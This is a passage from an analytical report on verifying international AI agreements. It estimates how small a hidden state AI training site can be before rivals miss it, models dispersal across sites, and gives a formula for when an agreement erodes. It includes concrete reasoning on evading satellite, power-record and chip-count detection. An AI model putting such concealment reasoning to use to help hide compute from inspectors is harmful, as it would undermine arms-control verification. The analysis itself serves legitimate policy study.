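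Dispersal also takes more people. Every site needs its own power supply, cooling, and technicians to install and repair the chips, and any of those people could reveal the project. A small team could in principle run one secure facility, but not dozens. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists whistleblower programs, staff interviews and national intelligence among the ways to check an agreement, and says that whistleblowing depends on the number and loyalty of accomplices. Dispersal increases their number without making them more loyal. Rahman rates whistleblower programs as highly effective against companies and other private groups but weak against states, which can make whistleblowing very dangerous.

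DiLoCo also puts a full copy of the model at every site, so a spy could steal the model from any of a project's thirty sites. But a missile that destroys one site destroys only a thirtieth of the chips and almost none of the progress, because the other sites can carry on from their own copies.

### The chance that the other side finds a site

If the other side has a chance p of finding each of n sites, and the chances are independent, it finds at least one with probability

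1 − (1 − p)^n

With 30 sites and a 5% chance for each, that is 1 − 0.95^30, or about 79%. The table applies the formula to the 10^27 FLOP example, with illustrative chances of 1% and 5% per site.

| Run | Sites | Total power | Chance of finding at least one, at 1% per site | At 5% per site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year, no loss from dispersal | 16 | 96 MW | 15% | 56% |
| 1 year, loss grows with sites | 31 | 186 MW | 27% | 80% |
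| 100 days, no loss from dispersal | 58 | 348 MW | 44% | 95% |
| 100 days, loss grows with sites | 155 | 930 MW | 79% | over 99.9% |

The one-year runs are riskier than they look here, because the other side would have more than three times as long to search and so would be more likely to find each site.

Real sites aren't independent, because they belong to one project. Suppose all 30 got their chips from the same supplier, and the other side could find them only by noticing that supplier, which it had a 5% chance of doing. It would then have a 5% chance of finding all 30 sites and a 95% chance of finding none. The average number of sites found is still 1.5, but the chance of finding at least one drops from 79% to 5%.

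The chances of finding each site can also stop being independent after the first discovery. Rahman notes that inspecting a single site can expose the wider operation, since its staff and purchase records may point to the others. The 79% chance of losing one site could then become close to a 79% chance of losing them all. But Rahman also warns that inspectors who find a site may not be able to prove that it was part of a larger training run.

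Dispersal hinders efforts to destroy a hidden project more than efforts to catch one. To show that a state has broken an exposure agreement, the other side needs to find only one site and convincing evidence of what the chips there were doing. But it needs to find most of the sites to stop the project by force, as MAIM requires. If it has an independent 5% chance of finding each of 30 sites, it would typically find one or two.

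### Fewer sites every year

Better algorithms reduce the number of sites a project needs, as well as the number of chips. If the compute needed to reproduce a capability falls 10x a year, a 100-day run that needs 58 sites today would need six after one year and one after two, ignoring the loss from dispersal. If each site has a 5% chance of being discovered, the other side's chance of finding at least one would drop from 95% today to 26% after one year and 5% after two. At 3x a year, getting down to one site would take a little under four years.

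The number of sites falls even more steeply when the compute lost to splitting is included, from 155 to nine and then to one, because a project with fewer sites also wastes less compute. Splitting a project across sites is most useful to a state that can't wait those two to four years.

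## How small a facility can be and still be found

The 1% and 5% chances of discovery in the dispersal example were illustrative, because nobody has published real ones. Researchers roughly estimate that a data center nobody is trying to hide stops looking unusual below around 10,000 H100e, or 10 MW. A site that a government is working to hide might escape notice even at ten times that size. There is little evidence for either figure.

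The fullest public treatment is *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), from the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit. Koopmanschap and Barten sorted the checks in eight proposals for international AI agreements by purpose and asked at what facility size each kind stops working.

### Three tasks, and why the search fails first

Under an agreement that relies on controlling chips, inspectors have to prevent prohibited uses of the chips they already monitor, follow every new chip from the factory to a monitored site, and find undeclared chips.

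As the compute needed for a violation falls, more owners could commit one, so monitoring known chips gets more expensive but not much less reliable. Inspectors can check each chip on site and, as a last resort, cut the building's power. Monitoring is easier under an exposure agreement, because the declared projects are allowed to train what they like.

Tracking new chips is feasible because few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory they use, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. In the worst case, governments could halt production. If less advanced chips became good enough, a state might be able to make them in a secret factory, but Koopmanschap and Barten expect that factory to be larger and easier to find than the data centers it supplied.

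The search for undeclared chips gets harder as sites shrink, because a smaller site looks more like an ordinary building and there are more ordinary buildings of that size to rule out. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect the search to fail first, although existing proposals focus more on monitoring known chips.

They add that if inspectors follow every new chip, the search only has to succeed once, when the agreement starts. That is true as long as the smallest cluster that matters stays the same size. If better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed, a cluster of 2,000 chips that could safely be ignored in the first year may matter in the third, and inspectors will have to search again for smaller sites.

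### From 100,000 H100e down to 100

CoreWeave's data center in Chester, Virginia, is a little below the largest of these sizes. Epoch AI's *Satellite Explorer* puts it at 88,000 H100e, 82 MW and $3.1 billion. The images show cleared land where a third building is going up. Analysts judged that the second building was running because the spinning fans on its cooling tower left colored streaks in the image. Epoch AI looks for cooling equipment, backup generators and electrical substations. A site with 100,000 H100e usually has all of them, along with large power lines, many suppliers and some press coverage.

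At 10,000 H100e, the cooling equipment is the best clue. The site has to get rid of about 10 MW of heat, usually with rows of cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which make economic sense only above 5 to 10 MW. The chips fit in a building of about 2,000 square meters. In the United States, only 3% of commercial buildings under 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones, so a small building with this much cooling stands out.

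Power records are less decisive at this size. Unlike most commercial buildings, a data center draws nearly as much electricity at three in the morning as at noon, but so do paper mills, chemical plants and cryptocurrency mines. The US government has identified 137 of those mines, some drawing as much as 500 MW. There are also between 335 and 1,325 ordinary data centers above 10 MW worldwide, according to an estimate that Koopmanschap and Barten consider likely to be too low. A rival that can get power records could use them to list perhaps a few thousand places to look at more closely.

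A 1 MW site with 1,000 H100e doesn't need cooling towers. It can use air-cooled chillers, long metal boxes on the roof or beside the building, as hospitals, hotels and supermarkets do. Its power use is similar to that of a cold-storage warehouse. Satellite images can still help confirm a tip about a particular address, but they are unlikely to reveal the site without one.

A site with 100 H100e fits in a 12-meter shipping container with ordinary air-conditioning units outside, and nothing visible from the outside identifies it as an AI facility. Packaged units of this kind cool 43% of American commercial buildings. The site draws about 100 kilowatts, as much as many mid-size businesses, and the United States has millions of those.

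Human sources also become scarcer as sites shrink, though more gradually. A smaller site employs fewer people, needs fewer permits and attracts less attention. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI's warning that some data centers are too obscure to appear in news reports, rumors or existing databases. These are commercial sites whose owners have no particular reason to hide them.

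Infrared images help somewhat with larger facilities. Scher and Thiergart note that a working data center may stay within a narrow temperature range all day because its chips run continuously. They also warn that satellites probably can't tell AI data centers from other kinds, so someone still has to go inside to check.

### What the satellite test measured

The 10,000 figure is based on a program that the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer wrote in 2025 to recognize data centers in satellite images. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it recognized every data center above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below that size. Those four had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW, and one was a small university cluster.

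Four buildings are a small sample, and none of them was between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the program might stop working at 4 MW or at 9. Koopmanschap and Barten don't say how many larger sites it recognized. If there were 20, recognizing all of them would still be consistent with a true miss rate of up to 14%, at the 95% confidence level.

Recognizing a data center in a picture is also easier than searching a country for one. If analysts run such a program on a million buildings and it wrongly flags one in a thousand, they have to check a thousand false alarms to find perhaps one hidden site. An intelligence agency could do that, but the number of lookalikes grows quickly as facilities get smaller, and the agency can't visit every supermarket with a rooftop chiller. The sample also can't include data centers that somebody has hidden successfully.

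MIRI researchers Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) reached the same figure by judgment in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They think intelligence services could probably locate data centers as small as about 10,000 H100e, are unsure about 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. They cite no test for these figures, and Koopmanschap and Barten based their three tasks on this work, so the agreement between the two papers is weaker support than it looks. MIRI's estimate still adds some support because it covers intelligence services, which have informants and intercepted messages that researchers using open sources lack.

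Scher and colleagues expect a government searching its own territory to do much better. Under their plan, the government registers all clusters above 1,000 H100e within ten days and all those above 100 within a hundred days, because it can demand reports, read sales records and enter buildings. A rival government needs permission to do any of this. The smallest facility that can be found therefore depends on who is looking, and an exposure agreement has to assume that the host government may not want the site found.

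### Counting chips instead of buildings

A rival can also add up all the chips ever made, subtract those it can account for, and see how many are left. Koopmanschap and Barten do this with Epoch AI's figures for the end of 2025. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to particular companies. Of the other 4.5 million, about 1.12 million belonged to Chinese customers, whom Epoch AI counts as one group, and 3.36 million to everybody else.

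Koopmanschap and Barten give the 20 million figure in chips, but the unit must be H100e. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's holdings at about 5 million H100e, roughly a quarter of the world's total, which implies the same 20 million. The number of physical chips is smaller because many are faster than an H100.

Most of the 4.5 million are probably in ordinary commercial use. Epoch AI thinks that "neoclouds", smaller companies that rent out AI chips, may own most of the Nvidia chips it hasn't assigned to anyone. Tesla alone reported 120,000 H100e. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace much of the remainder. They guess that a thorough investigation would leave on the order of a million unexplained, but nobody has carried one out.

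Smuggling could account for a good part of the missing chips. Epoch AI estimates that between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100e entered mainland China in 2024 and 2025 in breach of American export controls, mostly through server assemblers and smaller cloud companies in Asia. If so, many of the missing chips are probably serving Chinese AI companies, but American officials would still want to know whether any are in a secret state project.

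The count limits how large a hidden stock can be. If only a million H100e are missing, nobody has secretly assembled five million. But a million would still fill 100 sites of 10,000 H100e each, and it is more than three times what the 100-day, 10^27 FLOP training run needs.

The count also doesn't show where the chips are or who uses them, because Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* tracks only ownership. A chip traced to a large company could be in any building that the company owns or rents. The million is therefore an upper limit only on chips without a known owner. If a government ran a hidden project with one of its own companies, the chips would be among the 15.7 million that appear accounted for. Ten thousand H100e is 0.2% of what Google owns, so a rival would need inspections or reliable inventories to notice that they were missing.

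The ceiling also rises as factories produce more chips. Liang's figures imply that the world had roughly 44 million H100e by July 2026. If the same share of these were unexplained, the gap would now be about 2 million H100e.

### Evidence that depends less on size

A facility with fewer chips uses less power, gives off less heat and needs less building space. The traces left by buying chips, moving them and hiring people to use them shrink more slowly. Scher and colleagues rated how useful each kind of evidence would be to one country checking on another.

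| Evidence | 100,000 H100e | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites and aircraft | very useful | very useful | somewhat useful | no rating |
| Electric power | very useful | very useful | no rating | no rating |
| Supply-chain records | very useful | very useful | very useful | very useful |
| Whistleblowers | very useful | very useful | very useful | very useful |
| Interviews and informants | somewhat useful | somewhat useful | somewhat useful | somewhat useful |
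| Black-market monitoring | no rating | very useful | very useful | very useful |

These ratings are judgments, and some of them look generous.

Purchase records are the most convincing evidence of a small facility. An order for 1,000 chips produces an invoice, a shipment and a payment, just as an order for 100,000 does. Scher and colleagues argue that even classified government programs have probably bought their chips through traceable channels at some point. Baker and colleagues note that suppliers of many other specialized data center components also keep records, and *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) proposes using customs data to follow the important components across borders. Small orders are still easier to overlook among thousands of others. In a separate rating for governments searching their own territory, Scher and colleagues downgrade supply-chain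 records to "somewhat useful" at 100 H100e.

Custody goes further than sales records because it follows each chip for its whole life. In the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, every country registers its chip clusters, with serial numbers where available, updates the register every 90 days, and announces any transfer at least 14 days ahead. A broken chip counts as working until inspectors certify that it has been destroyed. Under such a system, a missing chip leaves the same discrepancy in the records whether it went to a container or a giant campus.

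But custody has to be extremely accurate to help much against small sites. An error of 0.1% in a stock of 20.2 million H100e leaves about 20,000 unaccounted for, enough for two sites at the detection limit. Custody also doesn't cover chips that dropped out of the records before the system began.

Scher and colleagues rate whistleblowers as equally useful for sites of every size, while Koopmanschap and Barten say smaller sites leave fewer human traces. A rough calculation supports the second view. If each person who knows about a project has a 1% chance of reporting it, independently of the others, a project known to 300 people has a 95% chance of exposure and one known to 30 has a 26% chance. But the number of people doesn't fall as fast as the number of chips. Cutting a project from 10,000 chips to 1,000 removes many technicians, but most of the researchers, buyers and officials who approved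 it remain.

Scher and colleagues expect people to come forward because, in their scenario, widespread fear of superintelligence has led states to sign a treaty to stop it. An exposure agreement doesn't require that fear. The staff of a hidden project might see their work as insurance against a rival they are sure is cheating too. In that case, the 1% figure could be far too high. Rahman's doubts about whistleblowing inside states apply fully here.

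Recruitment leaves traces because the work needs rare skills. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people could contribute to frontier AI research. A rival can track a group that size and notice when members stop publishing or change employers without explanation. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests using financial intelligence to spot hiring and chip rentals, and interviewing researchers and people close to them. The paper also notes that nobody can reliably tell whether an interviewee is lying. The CIA and the NSA require all their staff to take polygraph tests, but scientists have not established that the tests work for screening.

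Watching researchers is most useful for finding a project that is trying to invent something. A hidden project that copies its methods and data from a declared one needs fewer well-known researchers, and a site that only runs a finished model needs fewer still.

### If somebody is hiding the site

Nearly all of this evidence concerns data centers whose owners don't mind being seen. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they know little about the others. They think a site with 100,000 H100e would be difficult to conceal, but they can't rule out hidden sites of between 10,000 and 100,000. They also list relying on a single analysis, Clymer's, as a limitation. That analysis shows that a site with 10,000 H100e can be detected, but leaves open whether smaller ones can. Intelligence agencies may already do better.

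The detection limit could be lower than 10,000 H100e because intelligence agencies are better at finding facilities than public researchers, or higher because states are better at hiding them than ordinary companies. Scher and colleagues concede that states may find it hard to detect secret efforts, for example inside military facilities. Koopmanschap and Barten leave out how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement, which is most of the problem an exposure agreement has to solve.

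A site with 10,000 H100e would need eight years to finish the 10^27 FLOP run, while one with 100,000 would need less than ten months. If a state could hide the larger site, it could already do a training run bigger than Grok 3's at a single secret location. If it could hide only 10,000 H100e, it could still run the 100,000 copies in the inference example.

A cautious government would therefore want to know how well its rival's agencies can find deliberately hidden sites, but that information is secret. Governments could test their own agencies by having one team set up a site and another look for it. Until somebody publishes the results of such a test, 10,000 H100e is a reasonable estimate of the smallest ordinary data center that can be found, but an optimistic one for a hidden site.

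The smallest detectable facility, whatever its size today, will hold more H100e in future, because satellites and power meters detect heat and electricity rather than computation, and newer hardware does more computation per watt. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* describes a site in Nebraska with 199,000 H100e and 237 MW for its computing hardware, or about 8,400 H100e for every 10 MW. Epoch AI projects that the site will have 904,000 H100e and 395 MW by the third quarter of 2028. At that ratio, 10 MW would support nearly 23,000 H100e in a building that looks no different from above.

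## How long an exposure agreement would hold

If better algorithms cut compute needs 3x a year, a project that takes 290,000 H100e today will fit inside a single undetected site in about three years. Faster progress or the use of several sites could shorten that to a few months. The project might also never fit, because the capability it is meant to achieve could become harder to reach while the algorithms improve. Whether that happens depends on what a government fears its rival will do with AI, which can change the timeline more than any other factor.

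### The erosion formula

Let N0 be the number of chips that a decisive capability would take today, and let a be the factor by which better algorithms cut the compute needed for a fixed capability each year. After t years, a project pursuing that capability needs N0 ÷ a^t chips.

The capability may not stay fixed, though. A cyberweapon that would work this year may fail next year because the target's defenses have improved, and the project will then need a better model. Let b be the yearly growth in the effective compute that a decisive capability demands. If b is 1, the demand stays the same, and if b is 2, it doubles every year. The chips needed after t years are then

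N0 × (b ÷ a)^t

The state can spread these chips over k sites, each of which has to stay under the detection limit, L. The other side can improve its search and lower that limit by a factor of d every year. The project fits once the chips per site equal the limit:

N0 × (b ÷ a)^t ÷ k = L ÷ d^t

Solving for t gives

t = ln(N0 ÷ (k × L)) ÷ ln(a ÷ (b × d))

The numerator depends on how far the project is from fitting within the limit today, and the denominator depends on how fast that gap closes. The formula applies only while a is greater than b × d. Otherwise, the number of chips needed falls no faster than the limit does, and a project that exceeds the limit today will continue to exceed it.

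The formula applies to training. A state that only wants to run a finished model may not have to wait at all, since the 100,000 copies in the inference example would already fit. Barnett (2026) says in *The Closing Window* that a model that takes 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on a cluster of just a few.

### Some illustrative scenarios

The table assumes the 10^27 FLOP training run uses 290,000 H100e, the detection limit is 10,000 H100e, and the search gets no better or worse (d = 1). The results are illustrative because nobody knows whether a 10^27 FLOP model would be decisive.

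| Yearly efficiency gain (a) | One site, fixed requirement | Ten sites, fixed requirement | One site, requirement doubles yearly (b = 2) | One site, requirement grows 5x yearly (b = 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | 3.1 years | 1.0 | 8.3 | never |
| 10x | 1.5 years | 0.5 | 2.1 | 4.9 |
| 20x | 1.1 years | 0.4 | 1.5 | 2.4 |
| 60x | 0.8 years | 0.3 | 1.0 | 1.4 |

The 3x row is probably the best guide for a capability that nobody has reached yet. If the agreement keeps the declared projects from reaching it, a hidden project has no finished model to learn from and has to rely on slower progress at the frontier. The faster rows fit a state that has already reached the capability in its declared project and wants a second copy that its rival can't bomb.

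The table gives the time until the project can start training, and a 100-day run adds about three months. A state could train for longer on fewer chips. If efficiency improves 3x a year, a one-year run that needs 79,000 H100e at today's efficiency could start at a single site after 1.9 years and finish after 2.9, a few months sooner than the 100-day run.

The figures for ten sites are a little too low because they ignore the compute that a project loses by splitting its training across sites. On Epoch AI's trend, ten sites need nearly 1.6 times as much compute as one, which raises the one-year figure to 1.4 years. Using ten sites also gives the other side ten chances to find one.

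### Which inputs matter most

The number of chips and the detection limit are both very uncertain, but they enter the formula only through a logarithm. If algorithmic efficiency grows 3x a year and the requirement stays fixed, a tenfold error in either moves the date by 2.1 years. If a state could hide 100,000 H100e at one site, which the public evidence can't rule out, it would have to wait only one year. If its rival could find anything above 1,000 H100e, the state would have to wait 5.2 years.

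The growth rates matter more, especially when a is close to b × d. If efficiency improves 3x a year, the wait is 3.1 years with a fixed requirement, 4.9 years if the requirement grows 1.5x a year, 8.3 if it doubles each year, and over 18 if it grows 2.5x a year. If the requirement also grows 3x a year, the wait is infinite. In the 8.3-year case, raising the efficiency gain by 10% would shorten the wait to 6.7 years, while raising the detection limit by 10% would shorten it only to 8.1 years.

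Better detection could in principle cancel out better algorithms. Scher and Thiergart note that inspectors have to monitor more and more compute to catch training to the same level of capability. But to offset a 3x annual gain in algorithmic efficiency, inspectors would have to find sites a third as large each year. After four years, the detection limit would have to fall from 10,000 H100e to about 120, roughly what fits in a shipping container. Detection that improves 1.5x a year is easier to imagine and would extend the 3.1 years to 4.9.

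New chips have the opposite effect. If a site with the same power can hold 1.4 times as many H100e each year, the limit rises at that rate and the 3.1 years shrink to 2.3, provided the hidden project can get the new chips.

The efficiency gain may not stay constant either. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) examines whether AI systems that do AI research could keep speeding up progress even if the number of chips and human researchers stayed the same. For this to happen, AI has to take over research tasks fast enough, and each chip has to support more and more research. Tadepalli measures the second condition by how many times effective compute doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Progress can keep speeding up only if this number is above 1. The estimate is 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52.

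Progress keeps accelerating in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations. The share is 0% among the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency gains and 85% among the fifth with the fastest, so fast gains would probably also speed up over time. If efficiency rose 3x in the first year, 6x in the second and 12x in the third, a project at one site would fit after 2.2 years, instead of 3.1 years at a steady 3x a year. Tadepalli's model leaves out researchers' need for compute to run experiments and train models, which would hold back a small hidden project more than a large open one.

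### Better algorithms also raise the frontier

The discussion so far has assumed that a hidden project only has to catch up with a target, but the developers with the most chips use the better algorithms too. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025) separates two effects of efficiency. The access effect is that a given level of performance gets cheaper, so more people can reach it. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labeled photographs, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that a given amount of spending buys better performance, which benefits the biggest spenders as much as anyone.

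Suppose a large developer is the first to reach capability X. By the time efficiency has improved enough for a smaller developer to reach X, the large one has moved on to a further capability, Y. A hidden project is in the smaller developer's position.

The same pattern shows up in the price of using models. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) finds that the price of a given benchmark score falls by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, while the price of running the newest models rises by a factor of 3 to 18. In *Cut Off*, Leicht gives the example of Mythos, an Anthropic model that is very good at finding security flaws. A model as good as Mythos might be cheap next year, but that doesn't make Mythos 2 cheaper than Mythos. Leicht believes rivals need the best AI available, in which case getting last year's capability at a low price doesn't help them much.

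Forecasts of the number of large models also depend on whether the compute threshold is fixed or rises with the largest model. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) predicts that the number of models above any fixed amount of training compute will rise faster and faster until 2028. It expects the number trained with at least a tenth of the largest model's compute to stay at about 15 a year.

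A hidden project that had to match the best open model would need its effective compute to grow as fast as the frontier developers' does. Their physical training compute grows 5x a year (Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of 4x to 6x). Their algorithms also improve, so their effective compute grows by a factor of 5 × a each year, or 15x if efficiency improves 3x a year.

A hidden project that has to match the frontier therefore has b = 5a. The efficiency gain cancels out, so the number of chips the project needs grows fivefold a year however fast algorithms improve. Even if companies stopped adding chips to their training runs, b would equal a, and the number the project needs would not fall.

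If the 10^27 FLOP run is at today's frontier, a hidden site with 10,000 H100e can do a 29th as much computation in the same 100 days. With effective compute at the frontier growing 15x a year, that puts the site about 15 months behind. Efficiency gains improve the site 3x over the next year, but the frontier improves that much in about five months, so the site falls another seven months behind every year. If efficiency improves 10x a year instead, the frontier also advances faster, and the site starts ten months behind and falls about five months further behind each year.

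Many requirements probably lie somewhere in between. In the scenario where the requirement doubles every year, for instance, the target moves about a quarter as fast as the frontier. It rises 16-fold in four years, roughly what the frontier gains in one year at 15x. A hidden project that gained 3x a year would never reach a target that moved more than about 40% as fast as the frontier.

### Whether spending will keep rising

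The frontier has moved this fast because developers responded to better algorithms by buying more chips. When DeepSeek released its efficient R1 model in early 2025, many commentators expected developers to buy fewer. But according to an Epoch AI essay, spending on AI compute had grown more than a thousandfold during the years when algorithms were improving fastest.

The essay attributes the AI spending to two things specific to AI. Better algorithms make a huge training run more worthwhile because the resulting model will be better, and cheaper AI can replace other things people pay for, above all labor. People often explain the spending by the Jevons paradox, the observation that using a resource more efficiently can increase total consumption of it. The essay calls this a weak analogy because efficiency usually lowers total use in modern energy markets, and more economical cars mostly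 save their owners money.

The history doesn't prove that efficiency caused the extra spending, since companies might have bought the chips anyway. The cause doesn't affect the erosion formula as long as the frontier keeps rising.

Some efficiency gains advance the frontier less than others. Epoch AI expects DeepSeek's changes to its model design to help even at unprecedented scale, which encourages bigger training runs. Distillation, by contrast, mostly makes existing capabilities cheaper. It is also one of the most useful methods for a hidden project, which could therefore gain from it without the frontier advancing by the same amount.

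The rebound could end if people ran out of uses for more AI. Spending on computers rose to about 1% of GDP by 2000 and then its share fell, even though computers kept getting cheaper. Compute spending may follow a similar path if AI stays at the level of a good chatbot. If AI can replace workers across the economy, the essay estimates that compute spending could grow 100-fold as a share of GDP, from 0.6% to the 60% that now goes to labor. The essay predicts the second outcome, and the agents now in use make it look more likely than it did in early 2025.

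Scaling up compute also takes time. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that every tenfold increase in a company's compute adds about a year between planning a project and using the result. It expected training compute to keep growing 5x a year for only another one or two years, and its latest figures still show that rate. Part of the growth has come from longer training runs. Epoch AI finds that training times have grown 1.4x a year and expects them to reach about nine months around 2027, beyond which longer runs stop making economic sense.

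The leading companies have also grown faster than the industry by taking a larger share of its chips. Once they have most of the chips, they can grow only as fast as total production. The industry's investment is already approaching $1 trillion a year, according to Epoch AI, so the frontier will probably slow down within a few years. A slowdown would help a hidden project whose target moves only partly with the frontier, but it wouldn't let a project that depends on shared algorithms catch up with the frontier.

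### The case that small models catch up anyway

More effective compute doesn't always give a useful advantage. In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) predict that the gap between the largest models and "meek" models, which a developer trains on a small, fixed budget, will eventually close.

They compare a developer who always spends $1,000 on training with one who starts at $1,000 and spends 3.6x more every year. Better hardware gives both of them 1.4x more compute per dollar each year, and better algorithms make that compute 2.8x more effective. So effective compute grows 3.9x a year for the meek developer and 14x for the other. Pretraining loss follows a scaling law:

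L = 1.7 + 1070 × C^(−0.155)

The loss can't fall below 1.7, and each tenfold increase in effective compute, C, removes only about 30% of what is left above that. With C0 for the 10^20 FLOP that $1,000 buys at the start, the gap between the two developers after t years is

gap = 1070 × [(3.9^t × C0)^(−0.155) − (14^t × C0)^(−0.155)]

The gap peaks at about 0.20 after a little over three years, then shrinks to about 0.09 after ten years and 0.03 after fifteen, when the larger developer would be spending nearly $200 billion on a single training run. With an older scaling law, in which compute lowers the loss more slowly, the peak comes after about ten years. Gundlach and colleagues call the period when large developers have a big advantage a "governance window", because regulators can still concentrate on a few companies.

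If this is right, even matching the frontier could become easy for a hidden project, because it would no longer need equal compute to come close. But the argument assumes that loss is a good measure of what models can do, and GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss and very different capabilities. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that reinforcement learning may break the pattern, and that tiny differences in loss can hide large differences in ability. Learning arithmetic, for example, improves a model's predictions on only the few passages that contain sums.

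The same three researchers and two colleagues prove in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) that small models always catch up in the long run on any measure that has a maximum, such as a test score out of 100%. On measures without a maximum, some gap remains forever unless the measure rises extremely slowly with compute, more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute.

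The gap between models can therefore narrow on one measure while it widens on another. Suppose one model gets each step of a task right 99% of the time and another 99.9%. On a test of single steps, they score almost the same. In a task that fails if any step fails, the first has an even chance of completing about 69 steps and the second about 693. A state that wants an AI to carry out a long cyberattack without mistakes would care about the difference in how many steps each model can complete.

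Chess has examples of both. Any budget smartphone can now beat the world champion, and a stronger chess engine doesn't change that, because the human hasn't improved to match. But the phone will still lose to a better engine on a much larger computer.

### Which capabilities are absolute and which are relative

An absolute capability is like beating the world champion. Better models elsewhere don't raise the level of skill required, so b is close to 1. A relative capability is like beating the other engine, and b rises as the opponent improves.

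| Capability | What sets the level a model needs | Likely growth in the requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Helping a novice make a biological weapon | Biology and access to materials | Close to none |
| Finding flaws in the software of an existing weapon | That software, until its owner repairs it | None, then a jump after repairs |
| Breaking into networks that frontier AI defends | The defender's newest models | As fast as the defender improves |
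| Automating AI research | The difficulty of the research | None to begin, rising for a project that has to win a race |
| Attacking more targets, or faster, than a rival can defend | Both sides' models and chips | As fast as the rival expands |

Biological weapons are the clearest absolute case. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in the *International AI Safety Report* that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices develop such weapons. Some models that could be useful for this take very little compute to train. Pilz and colleagues give the example of the protein model AlphaFold, which took about 10^20 FLOP. A single H100 running at 40% of its peak speed could train it in about three days.

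However, an exposure agreement between major powers doesn't depend much on this case. A government able to run a large AI project could probably make biological weapons without the project, and the weapons wouldn't give it a lasting advantage over a nuclear-armed rival.

The weapon's software is closer to MIRI's example of a decisive capability, a cyberweapon that disables a nuclear arsenal. Whether it is absolute depends on how the arsenal's owner responds. Heim and Pilz's *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities* describes a "critical period" between when a capability first appears and when others can reproduce it. Defenders can use that period to prepare. Anthropic did something like this in April 2026 when it gave Mythos to a small group of companies so that they could repair flaws in their software. If the arsenal's owner uses its own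 best model to repair its systems, an equally good model trained in secret will find little to attack. If the owner is slow to update its systems, the flaws remain and the attacker only has to wait until its training run fits under the detection limit.

Automating AI research could turn one kind of case into the other. Barnett counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it can substantially help to develop more dangerous models, even if it can't do great harm itself. The research itself determines how capable a model must be to do this, so a hidden project could reach that level through efficiency alone. But the state's rival would probably have automated its own research by then, on far more chips. The hidden project would gain a decisive lead only if the rival held back or missed something the project found.

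Barnett rates continued algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse, since nobody can make researchers forget a method. For an absolute capability, the problem therefore keeps getting worse after the date the formula gives. If algorithmic efficiency improves 3x a year, the chips needed for the 10^27 FLOP run would fall from 290,000 H100e to one in about 11 years, or in about five and a half years at 10x a year.

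Most military uses of AI are partly relative, because an opponent can respond, which is a reason to expect an agreement to last longer than three years. But the agreement fails as soon as a hidden site is large enough for one decisive capability, even if others need larger sites, and the first is likely to be an absolute one.

### When the open projects stop

The requirement for a relative capability rises only while the open projects keep improving. If both sides stopped their open projects, by agreement or for fear of an attack, b would fall toward 1, and a hidden project could start to catch up with a frontier it would otherwise never reach. A successful exposure agreement could cause this, since it is meant to deter both sides from carrying their projects through to the end.

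*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models such a pause between two countries, one six months ahead of the other. Both stop improving their models, but their stocks of compute keep doubling every six months. If the trailing country cheats on the first day, it needs 12 months to catch up with the leader's frozen model. If it waits a year, it needs 8.6 months, and after two years only 5.7. The visible gap between their models hasn't changed, but the leader has less than half as long to notice and respond.

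With less time to respond, the leader needs more intensive monitoring to deter cheating. In Gan's main example, the monitoring costs more than the pause is worth to either country once the catch-up time drops below 6.9 months, which happens in month 19. Halving the cost of monitoring would keep the agreement worthwhile until month 32, while doubling it would make the agreement not worth signing. If compute doubled every three months, the agreement would last only 11 months. These dates depend on values Gan chose for illustration, such as how much each country cares about being in control.

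In the model, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the frozen leader, but the leader restarts after three years and still reaches expert-level AI first. Cheating is therefore decisive only if the follower can use its temporary lead before the leader regains it. If a small advantage can disable an arsenal, a lead of a few months may be enough.

Gan's model also suggests that an agreement could end well before a hidden project fits under the detection limit, because the governments stop paying for the monitoring. Governments can also predict when they will lose sight of each other's projects. A government that expects this to happen in three years faces the deadline that exposure was meant to remove, and its reason to attack grows as the date approaches.

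## The precedent of uranium enrichment

In the 1940s, enriching uranium for a bomb took one of the largest buildings in the world. By the 1960s, engineers had a method that could do it in a space the size of a school cafeteria. Governments have been trying to find such plants ever since, and their record is the best available guide to what happens when a strategic activity becomes small enough to hide.

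### Two ways to enrich uranium

Only 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope a bomb needs, and nearly all the rest is uranium-238. Weapons typically use uranium that is about 90% uranium-235. The two isotopes are chemically identical, so enrichment plants separate them by mass, which differs by a little over 1%. The plants work with uranium hexafluoride, which becomes a gas at a fairly low temperature.

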